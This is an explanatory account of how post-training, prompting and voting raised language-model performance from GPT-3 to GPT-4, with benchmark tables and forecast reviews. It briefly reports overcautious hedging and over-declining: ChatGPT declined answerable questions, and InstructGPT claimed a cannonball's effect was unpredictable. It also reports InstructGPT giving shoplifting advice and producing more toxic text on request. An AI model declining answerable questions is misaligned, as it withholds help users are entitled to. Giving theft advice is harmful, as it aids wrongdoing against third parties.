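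The contractors agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, which limits how well any reward model can do. In one test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 69.6 percent of other contractors' choices.

### Step three: reinforcement learning

In the third step, nobody wrote or ranked anything. OpenAI took 31,144 customer prompts, had the model write a response to each, and scored the response with the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, while limiting how far each update could go. OpenAI repeated this for 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt. The quantity to maximise was

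E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with β set to 0.02. Suppose that in a response of 100 tokens, each token has become twice as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.02 × 100 × ln 2, or about 1.4. By the formula for the reward model, a response has to be good enough for people to prefer it four times out of five before its extra reward makes up for that.

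Without such a penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the contractors ranked. OpenAI tried values of β from 0 to 2. People rated the results best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at both ends of the range.

In the last term, *z* is a piece of GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets how much the model is rewarded for still predicting that text well. OpenAI added this term to reverse drops in performance on public tests.

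### What the contractors preferred

Contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. They also preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in this test because most of the prompts were bare instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best set of examples to put before a prompt so that GPT-3 would treat it as a request. InstructGPT's share of preferences fell from 85 percent to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given the best examples they found. In the reward model's formula, 85 percent corresponds to a reward difference of 1.73, and 71 percent to 0.90. If such differences add up, the examples closed about half of the gap.

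The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, though from different customers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also invented facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, it made up information in 21 percent of outputs, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, in a question-and-answer format, 69 percent of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 25 percent for GPT-3. When the prompt also told the model to write "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the gap shrank to 32 percent against 24, partly because InstructGPT declined so many questions.

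Some of the remaining mistakes seem to come from the training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, and OpenAI suspects that the training set had too few questions with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. The contractors had instructions to reward humility, so the reward model probably learned to favour hedging.

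InstructGPT followed harmful instructions too. GPT-3 responded to a question about stealing from a grocery store with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The two were about equally toxic with no instruction to be respectful or offensive, but InstructGPT produced more toxic text when prompted to be offensive.

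### What the training cost and what it damaged

Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 percent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a lower estimate of 0.31 percent. They counted the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning but not the text from GPT-3's original training data that OpenAI mixed in, which would add about 1.4 percentage points if each piece of text were full length. Neither figure includes the contractors' time.

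Reinforcement learning without the mixed-in text made the model worse on several public tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic on a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
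| French to English translation (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (percent correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a passage supports a conclusion (percent correct) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Mixing in the original text repaired most of this damage, and contractors did not like the outputs any less. A stronger penalty for drifting did not work as well. Even when OpenAI raised β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover.

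The fix worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. A version trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 without examples but 35.9 with them, slightly more than GPT-3 scored with examples. That version could evidently still answer the questions. Its score without examples was probably low because of how it phrased its answers, since every extra word lowers DROP's F1 score.

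### Instruction tuning on public datasets

Other researchers had tried instruction tuning before InstructGPT. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, used existing language tests, such as translation and classification, rewritten as instructions with answers, so nobody had to hire contractors to write new responses. Models trained this way also did better on kinds of test that weren't in their training.

OpenAI trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. Contractors rated both above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 given good examples in its prompt, and below the version trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 percent of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79 percent.

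Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to how people used the API. Public tests tend to use tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' prompts. About 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or ideas. The comparison favours InstructGPT because OpenAI trained and tested it on prompts from its own customers.

The public collections look much better on exams. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the highest MMLU score from another developer is 75.2 percent, for Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with this kind of tuning, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. Post-training tends to improve whatever its examples resemble, so a model's exam scores may not match how helpful people find it.

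### The models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI sold its models through the API under names that made it hard to tell how they differed. GPT-3 was called davinci, and the first version that followed instructions was davinci-instruct-beta. Then came text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. Text-davinci-002 had a different base model from 001, though only the number in the name changed. Its base was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on both text and code. Text-davinci-002 belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. AIwire (2022) noted in the week after ChatGPT's launch that OpenAI had not previously announced this series.

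*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes code-davinci-002 as GPT-3 with further training on code, and attributes its better reasoning to the code. That may be right, but the training data was also newer. According to AIwire, OpenAI said the model's series was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, whereas GPT-3's web pages came from 2019 and earlier. OpenAI also did not disclose the training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from code.

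*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the whole series with the same prompts and scoring, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the older models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of its tests. In Natural Questions, the model must answer factual questions without looking anything up. AGIEval consists of questions from exams for people, and the table covers only those in English.

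| Model | Type | Natural Questions | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3, base model | 17.8 | 22.0 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 with post-training | 7.1 | 25.1 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 with later post-training | 23.5 | 31.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5, base model | 29.2 | 48.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 trained on demonstrations | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 with RLHF | 38.1 | 44.3 |
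| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | ChatGPT's model in the API, March 2023 | 39.6 | 43.3 |
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 with RLHF | 48.4 | 57.1 |

Scores on the exam questions rose most with the new base model, and all three post-trained versions of GPT-3.5 scored four or five points below it. Scores on the factual questions changed less regularly. The first post-training of GPT-3 cut its score by more than half, while text-davinci-003 scored almost nine points above its base model. The models had to write out these answers, so part of the change may reflect how they phrased an answer or whether they attempted one.

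### Whether post-training adds skill or exposes it

A model may be able to do a task but fail to do it when simply asked. Its capability is what it can do with the best prompt, and its usability is how reliably it does the same thing with an ordinary prompt. Post-training clearly made GPT-3 more usable, but the effect on capability is harder to see.

In OpenAI's exam tests, the base GPT-4 matched the post-trained one on multiple-choice questions, which shows that RLHF added little to GPT-4's knowledge of the exam subjects. But the prompts included worked examples, which gave the base model the help it needed to produce an answer rather than another question, so the result doesn't show that it would have been as useful to somebody who typed in a question without examples.

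People preferred GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's 70.2 percent of the time. Both models had been through post-training, so this figure measures the whole improvement from one assistant to the next. On the reward model's scale, it corresponds to a difference of 0.86, half the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. This comparison is rough because the prompts and judges were different, but post-training GPT-3 may well have pleased people more than replacing GPT-3.5 with the far more capable GPT-4 did.

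Davidson and colleagues compared the benefits of post-training with those of larger training runs, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose post-training raises a model's test score from 50 to 60 percent. If the model was trained with compute *C*, and reaching 60 percent without post-training would take compute *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. They calculated the gain for post-training, prompting methods and tools from other people's published results. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and any extra training typically used less than 1 percent of the original compute.

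Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions. Training on demonstrations improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them further, by more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two factors gives 3,900. Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic because the training aimed directly at people's preferences. The estimate is so large mainly because making GPT-3 bigger did so little to improve its ability to follow instructions.

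They also report gains of more than 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests, and little or no gain on many other benchmarks. Such a large figure can arise when a model's size barely affects its score. On summarisation, GPT-3 scored 0.197 with 6 billion parameters and 0.196 with 175 billion, so even a small improvement from post-training looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. (In Ouyang and colleagues' results, each of the twelve models has the same score on both summarisation tests, which suggests a copying error.) On TruthfulQA, the smallest InstructGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative than the full GPT-3 did, but slightly fewer true answers than a GPT-3 of its own size.

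The size of InstructGPT's training set also suggests that post-training mostly exposed existing skills. The demonstrations totaled about 620,000 tokens, too few to contain much chemistry or law. Over 96 percent of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French, and when asked for a story in Swedish, it wrote the right story, though mostly in English. It must have learned both languages during its original training.

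Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. Post-training raised the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt but slightly lowered the share they solved at least once in 100 attempts. A base model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 100 attempts more than 99 percent of the time. If post-training raises the chance per attempt to 50 percent, the model becomes far more useful, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts hardly changes.

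Post-training does sometimes add skill. The rise on RTE from 61 to 77 percent, with examples in the prompt for both models, is hard to explain as better instruction-following. And further training on enough new material certainly adds skill. To make Minerva, Google trained PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific and mathematical text, using about 10 percent as much compute as the original training. The version with 8 billion parameters then beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest tests, a gain of more than 67 by Davidson and colleagues' measure. But the short training runs behind InstructGPT and GPT-4's exam results seem mostly to have made existing skill easier to use. That matters a great deal in practice, because people who don't know the right prompt can't benefit from a skill that only appears with it.

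### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model to InstructGPT". It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. To train the reward model, OpenAI randomly selected messages the chatbot had written in conversations with contractors, sampled several alternatives to each, and had contractors rank them. It then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the process several times.

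OpenAI's announcement also traces some of ChatGPT's flaws to its training. ChatGPT was often wordy, because contractors preferred longer answers that looked thorough. It also sometimes gave plausible but false answers. One reason is that the best answer depends on the information stored in the model's parameters, but contractors wrote demonstrations from their own knowledge. If a contractor gives the year of an obscure treaty and the parameters contain nothing about it, training on that answer teaches the model to produce a year anyway. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

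### Why the chat window changed people's judgement

Little about ChatGPT was new to people who had followed OpenAI's models closely. Its post-training method was public, and in tests by Zheng and colleagues, ChatGPT scored within two points of text-davinci-003, an ordinary API model, on both factual and exam questions. Yet public opinion of language models changed after the release of ChatGPT, not after that of text-davinci-003.

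The most obvious reason is that ChatGPT was free and people didn't need to be developers to use it. They could now ask about their own work or hobby, where they could tell a good answer from a bad one, and ask again if they doubted the result. They no longer had to rely on transcripts that somebody else had selected.

ChatGPT's users also no longer needed to know how to write a prompt. A newcomer who typed a question into GPT-3 might get back more questions and reasonably conclude that it was useless. With ChatGPT, a first attempt was a much fairer test of what the model could do. Most people had never used a large language model before, so they saw the results of two and a half years of better base models and post-training all at once.

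A conversation also makes it easier to recover from a bad answer. If a model handles a request properly half the time, as GPT-3 did with the question about a piece of code, three independent attempts give an 87.5 percent chance of at least one good answer. In a chat, the user can get those attempts by writing "no, I meant the other one", without composing a new prompt. Real attempts are not independent, and retrying only helps people who can recognise a good answer. Others may overestimate the model, because post-training made its wrong answers fluent and direct too.

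OpenAI seems to have expected a smaller response to ChatGPT. It called the launch a research preview and invited users to report problems, offering up to $500 in API credits through a contest. In 2023, OpenAI labelled its old interface, in which a model continues a text, "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models through it. It withdrew davinci and the text-davinci models in January 2024. On its *davinci-002* page, OpenAI describes the replacement for the original GPT-3 as a base model not trained to follow instructions, and advises most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead.

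## Prompting and step-by-step reasoning

A model's parameters stay the same once training ends, but its test scores can keep rising as people find better ways to use it. When testers gave Google's PaLM school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and asked for the answers, it solved 12.5 percent. When they put eight worked solutions in the prompt, sampled 40 answers to each problem and kept the most common one, it solved 74.4 percent. Researchers call this elicitation, which means finding the prompts, sampling settings or light training that bring out what a model can already do.

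### One problem, answered directly and in steps

Few-shot prompts originally paired each question with only its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight examples that also included the steps leading to the answer, which they called a chain of thought. A model that continues the pattern writes steps for the new problem too.

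In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example problem with only its answer, the model answered that 27 apples were left. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

The steps help because a transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, roughly two operations per parameter. For a model the size of GPT-3, that is about 350 billion operations, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a ten-step problem. A 40-token solution therefore gets about 40 times as many operations as a one-token answer. The operations for each token also take place in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations can build on one another. To answer "9" directly, the model has to do the subtraction and the addition before it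 writes anything. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the computation for later tokens can start from the 3.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone improved accuracy. They had Google's LaMDA write a row of dots as long as the necessary equation before it answered. It solved 6.4 percent of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 6.5 percent when it answered directly and 14.3 percent when it wrote out steps. The extra tokens seem to help only if they contain intermediate results. Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either (6.1 percent), which suggests the model was using the steps to reach its answer when it wrote them first.

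An equation alone was also not enough for GSM8K problems. In one, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 percent more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which uses minutes in place of points and is also miscalculated. When it wrote out the steps in words, it got 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

### The model sizes at which written steps helped

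The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved in Wei and colleagues' tests, with solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 (Google) | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
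| text-davinci-002 | Presumed 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out reasoning steps only helps models with around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results the steps tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The size needed evidently varies by model family. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, so their scores often fell.

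Larger models can also get steps wrong. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

The researchers also read samples of LaMDA's solutions. Of 50 with the right answer, 48 had sound steps, so the model had rarely reached the answer by chance. Another 50 had the wrong answer, but 23 of these were nearly right, with a small error such as a wrong sum or a missing step.

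Writing out the steps did little for math problems that need only one operation. The largest PaLM model solved 94.1 percent of them with or without written steps. On a quiz about everyday common sense, writing out the steps lowered text-davinci-002's score from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

Text-davinci-002 appears in the paper as GPT-3, but it had a newer base model, so its 46.9 percent doesn't show what the GPT-3 of 2020 could have done with the same prompt. With the same worked examples, OpenAI's code-davinci-001 solved 14.6 percent of GSM8K problems and code-davinci-002 solved 60.1 percent. Better prompting and better models both raised scores, and the prompting helped newer models much more.

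### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced hand-written worked examples with one sentence. They put "Let's think step by step." after the question and let the model continue. Then they gave the whole text back to the model with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" at the end, and took the first number it produced. The method probably works because sentences like "Let's think step by step." usually come before worked solutions in the training text.

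On GSM8K, the sentence raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent and the largest PaLM's from 12.5 to 43.0. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, text-davinci-002 went from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Small models again gained nothing. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 series, whose larger models improved sharply. This is more direct evidence that the 2020 model had some skill not reflected in its published scores.

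The sentence did not help with common-sense questions, though the scores may be a little unfair. For example, one question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". The official answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly.

### Voting over sampled answers

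If nearly half of a model's wrong solutions contain only a small slip, another attempt may well avoid it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore sampled 40 solutions to each problem, at a temperature high enough to make them differ, and kept the most common final answer:

answer = the *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

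Here aᵢ is the final answer of solution *i*, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer equals *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for *a*. A solution's steps affect only which answer it reaches, so two quite different solutions that both end in 18 count as two votes for 18.

Choosing the most common answer among many samples corrects a model's errors when they are scattered, but reinforces errors that many samples share. Suppose that 40 percent of a model's solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong ones. Among 40 samples, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one about 4, so the vote is nearly always right. But if half of the solutions make the same mistake, the vote will usually choose that mistake, and a single sample would be right more often.

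On GSM8K, errors were scattered enough for voting to help every model tested. Voting raised the largest PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent and code-davinci-002's from 60.1 to 78.0, but the 20-billion-parameter UL2's only from 4.1 to 7.3. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution. This made almost no difference (74.1 percent for PaLM), because good and bad solutions had nearly equal probabilities.

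Voting takes about 40 times as much computation as a single solution. It only works when answers can match exactly, so it can be used to find the number of apples in a problem but not the best wording of a letter.

The table shows how much two models' GSM8K scores changed while their parameters stayed the same. Kojima and colleagues measured these percentages or collected them from the other papers.

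| Method | text-davinci-002 | PaLM, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with written steps | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| "Let's think step by step", with voting | Not given | 70.1 |
| Eight examples with written steps, with voting | Not given | 74.4 |

Before these methods, the best score on GSM8K was 55 percent. It came from a GPT-3 model trained on 7,500 similar problems and a second network of the same size trained to judge the first one's solutions.

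### Competition mathematics in 2021

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high school contests that need more than the simple operations of school arithmetic. In one, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours. A program checks only the final answer, and the problems are not multiple choice, so guessing rarely works.

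For comparison, the researchers gave several university students 20 of the problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

When the MATH benchmark was introduced in 2021, GPT-3 scored 5.2 percent. The best score, 6.9 percent, came from a GPT-2 model that had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 but extra training on mathematics exercises. The models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, perhaps because most of them were small.

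Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 percent. In their table, the GPT-2 models gained 1.5 points between 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. They concluded that progress would probably need new algorithms instead of larger models.

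### How Minerva reached 50.3 percent

Fifteen months later, a model with 62 billion parameters, about a third as many as GPT-3, scored 43.4 percent. It was the middle size of Minerva, the version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that this text was mostly web pages and research papers, which they cleaned with care to keep the formulas intact. They tested the models with four worked solutions in the prompt. The vote used 64 sampled solutions from the largest model and 256 from each of the others.

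| Percent of MATH solved | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Minerva | 14.1 | 27.6 | 33.6 |
| Minerva with voting | 25.4 | 43.4 | 50.3 |

The new record is 43.4 points higher than the old one. PaLM accounts for 1.9 of those points, the further training for 24.8 and voting for 16.7. The table has no scores for Minerva without the written steps, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. But PaLM's 8.8 percent shows that a very large model and a good prompt weren't enough for competition problems.

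The further training helped much less with school arithmetic. With written steps and no voting, the largest PaLM scored 56.5 percent on GSM8K and the largest Minerva 58.8 percent. PaLM could already do most of what GSM8K requires once it had the right prompt, whereas the contest problems in MATH require techniques and notation that it had not learned well enough. Minerva's success on MATH therefore came from both new skill and better elicitation.

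At least some of Minerva's solutions don't look memorised. On a problem about a line parallel to y = 4x + 6, it got the right answer by a different method from the official solution. However, the program that marks MATH checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning is still marked correct if its answer is right.

The rise from 6.9 to 50.3 percent was also less sudden than it looks. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's davinci-002 with the same prompt, and it scored 19.1 percent. The published record was then still 6.9 percent, although a general-purpose model available to anyone through the API could solve almost three times as many problems.

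### From Minerva to GPT-4

The next large gain came from OpenAI in May 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a verifier, a model that judges solutions. In outcome supervision, the verifier learns from whether the final answer is right. In process supervision, it learns from people's judgements of each step, of which the researchers collected 800,000, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake does not count as a good example. The process-supervised model solved 78 percent of a representative sample of MATH problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that process supervision had an advantage of about 8 percent over outcome supervision, and that the additional training took about 0.001 percent of the original compute, not counting the human work.

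The figure comparable to those from 2021 and 2022 is 69.6 percent, which the same project achieved with a fine-tuned GPT-4 and ordinary voting. The 78 percent result did not count in forecasting contests on MATH because the verifier was trained on data that the contest rules excluded.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who made MATH, tried to explain the gain over the previous record. He puts the gain at 18 points, though it is 19.3 when measured from Minerva's 50.3 percent. He estimates that a larger and better-trained model would add about 6 points, and that the additional text such models usually learn from would add about 2 more. He attributes about 8 points to an earlier step in which OpenAI had the model write solutions to the training problems, kept those with the right answer, and trained the model on them. OpenAI did this only to get a uniform layout with one step per line,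 but other researchers had used a similar technique to raise a GSM8K score from 74 to 82 percent.

Steinhardt says this breakdown is a guess, and nobody outside OpenAI can fully check it. The largest Minerva was trained on 26 billion tokens of additional text, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. That could have held GPT-4 back, unless its text was better or its original training had already included plenty of mathematics. A run without the preparatory step would have measured the step's effect directly, but nobody published one.

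Researchers now test models on harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries and reports scores of 78.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.3 percent for GPT-5.

### What a failed attempt is evidence of

The essayist Gwern pointed out in 2020 that sampling can show that a model has some piece of knowledge, but not that it lacks it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the same year, he described GPT-3's benchmark performance as "sabotaged by bad prompts", among other handicaps. Wei and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments that standard prompting gives only "a lower bound" on what large models can do.

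Two of the researchers tried hard to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items by writing out steps, and failed. A third wrote one that worked perfectly. If the third had not tried, they could have reported in good faith that the model was unable to reverse a list.

If many skilled people try many prompts and none works, the model probably lacks the skill, or the skill is too hard to elicit to matter in practice. Further training is a stronger test. If a model still fails after a little training on examples of the task, a badly worded prompt is no longer a good explanation. Without tests like these, one could defend any claim about a model's hidden abilities by saying that nobody had found the right prompt yet.

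Successes need checking as well. A correct answer may have appeared in the model's training data or come up by chance. If somebody tries a hundred prompts and reports only the one that worked, the success partly reflects that person's ability to recognise the right answer. The results on GSM8K and MATH avoid most of this problem, because the researchers used the same prompt or method on a whole test and counted every failure.

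A skill that appears only under expert prompting is not yet dependable for ordinary users. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 prompts on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Accuracy was 78.7 percent with "Let's think step by step," 57.5 percent with "Let's think," and 15.5 percent with "Abrakadabra!" Users who typed in only the problem would have got the right answer 17.7 percent of the time, with no hint that a few more words would have made the model more than four times as accurate. Training a model on its own correct solutions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for MATH, is one way to make it write out steps without being asked.

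## Forecasts made from 2020 to 2022 and how they resolved

Most people who forecast language models' test scores between 2020 and 2022 guessed too low. The worst miss was on MATH, where paid forecasters expected the record to reach about 13 percent by June 2022 and it reached 50.3 percent. But curves fitted to GPT-3's own scores predicted later scores quite well, and forecasters who underrated language models were often too optimistic about other technology. These forecasts are easier to judge than most writing from the period because they came with a number, a date and a rule for settling the question.

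### Curves through GPT-3's scores

Brown and colleagues published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of tests, so anyone could try to extrapolate to larger models. *Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), an online post, judged the shape of the curve for each of 63 tests, mostly by eye. Scores seemed to be levelling off on HellaSwag, LAMBADA, several reading tests and WiC, the word-sense test on which GPT-3 did little better than chance. They seemed to be rising in a straight line on TriviaQA and ARC, and faster than that on arithmetic. The trends for WinoGrande and DROP were unclear. The post concluded that about half of the skills would gain little from a larger model.

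The first group did worst as a forecast. GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, up from GPT-3's 79.3, and PaLM beat chance on WiC. A reader had already pointed out that the method was weak because accuracy cannot pass 100 percent, so every curve has to flatten as it gets close, and GPT-3 was already nearly as good as people on some of these tests.

Another reader predicted that a company other than OpenAI would release a successor to GPT-3 with one to five trillion parameters and an API before the end of 2020. The reader declined an even bet on part of this because betting money made them nervous. No such model appeared that year.

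Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) is a more careful attempt at the same thing. Lukas Finnveden first corrected the scores for guessing and put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

He set the maximum about 5 percent above human performance where he had a figure for it, and guessed otherwise. He then averaged the tests within each of 11 categories, so that ten arithmetic tests would not outweigh everything else.

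Next he plotted these scores against each model's loss instead of its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed according to Kaplan's formulas. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line drawn against size would have understated how much models gain from being larger. Plotting against loss avoids this, as long as models with the same loss have about the same skills.

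He fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan's formulas to calculate how much compute each loss would require. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90 percent. The S-curves were his central guess, though he suspected they would be slightly too low.

Finnveden expected near-maximum scores to need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been "somewhat surprised" if 100 times had been enough. He thought 10,000 times might be enough, and that 100,000 to a million times more likely than not would be. Allowing for better software and cheaper hardware, he estimated that reaching those scores would cost $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years. He thought such a model could quite easily take over much customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not most of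 the economy.

### What happened to the curves

The cleanest test came in April 2022, when Google published PaLM's scores. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added them to the old graph without refitting the S-curves. PaLM's average matched the trend, but its scores were above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and below it on factual questions and on tests of choosing the next word or sentence.

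This was partly luck. The weighting of the categories was arbitrary, and the graph used Kaplan's formulas to place PaLM, which the Chinchilla paper had just called into question. Finnveden also pointed out that two years of better algorithms ought to have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3, so a result on the trend was mildly disappointing.

Finnveden (2023) later grouped his posts under the original title, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The last post covers PaLM 2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 tests he used. The table normalises these four scores with his formula, taking 100 as the maximum. It also gives his verdict and the shape that *Predictions for GPT-N* reported.

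| Test | Shape seen in 2020 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against Finnveden's curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Straight line | 35 | 95 | Above |
| HellaSwag | Levelling off | 72 | 94 | As expected |
| WinoGrande | Unclear | 55 | 75 | Below |
| DROP | Unclear | 37 | 81 | Below |

On average, GPT-4 performed as the trend predicted. But by then he had fitted the curves to PaLM as well as GPT-3 and replaced Kaplan's formulas with Chinchilla's, which predict better scores for the same compute. The 2023 comparison therefore tests his method more than his 2020 forecast.

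Finnveden's original statement about compute can be checked more directly. He thought that 100 times GPT-3's compute would fall short of near-maximum performance. GPT-4 used roughly 64 times as much compute as GPT-3 and averaged 86 percent of the maximum on these tests. That is high but not near-maximum, so he was right, though narrowly and on only four tests.

PaLM 2 is harder to compare with the trend because Google did not disclose its size. Finnveden relied on leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which imply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After allowing for how well Google had used that compute, he thought the plausible range was 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is slightly better than the trend at the low end of that range and slightly worse at the high end.

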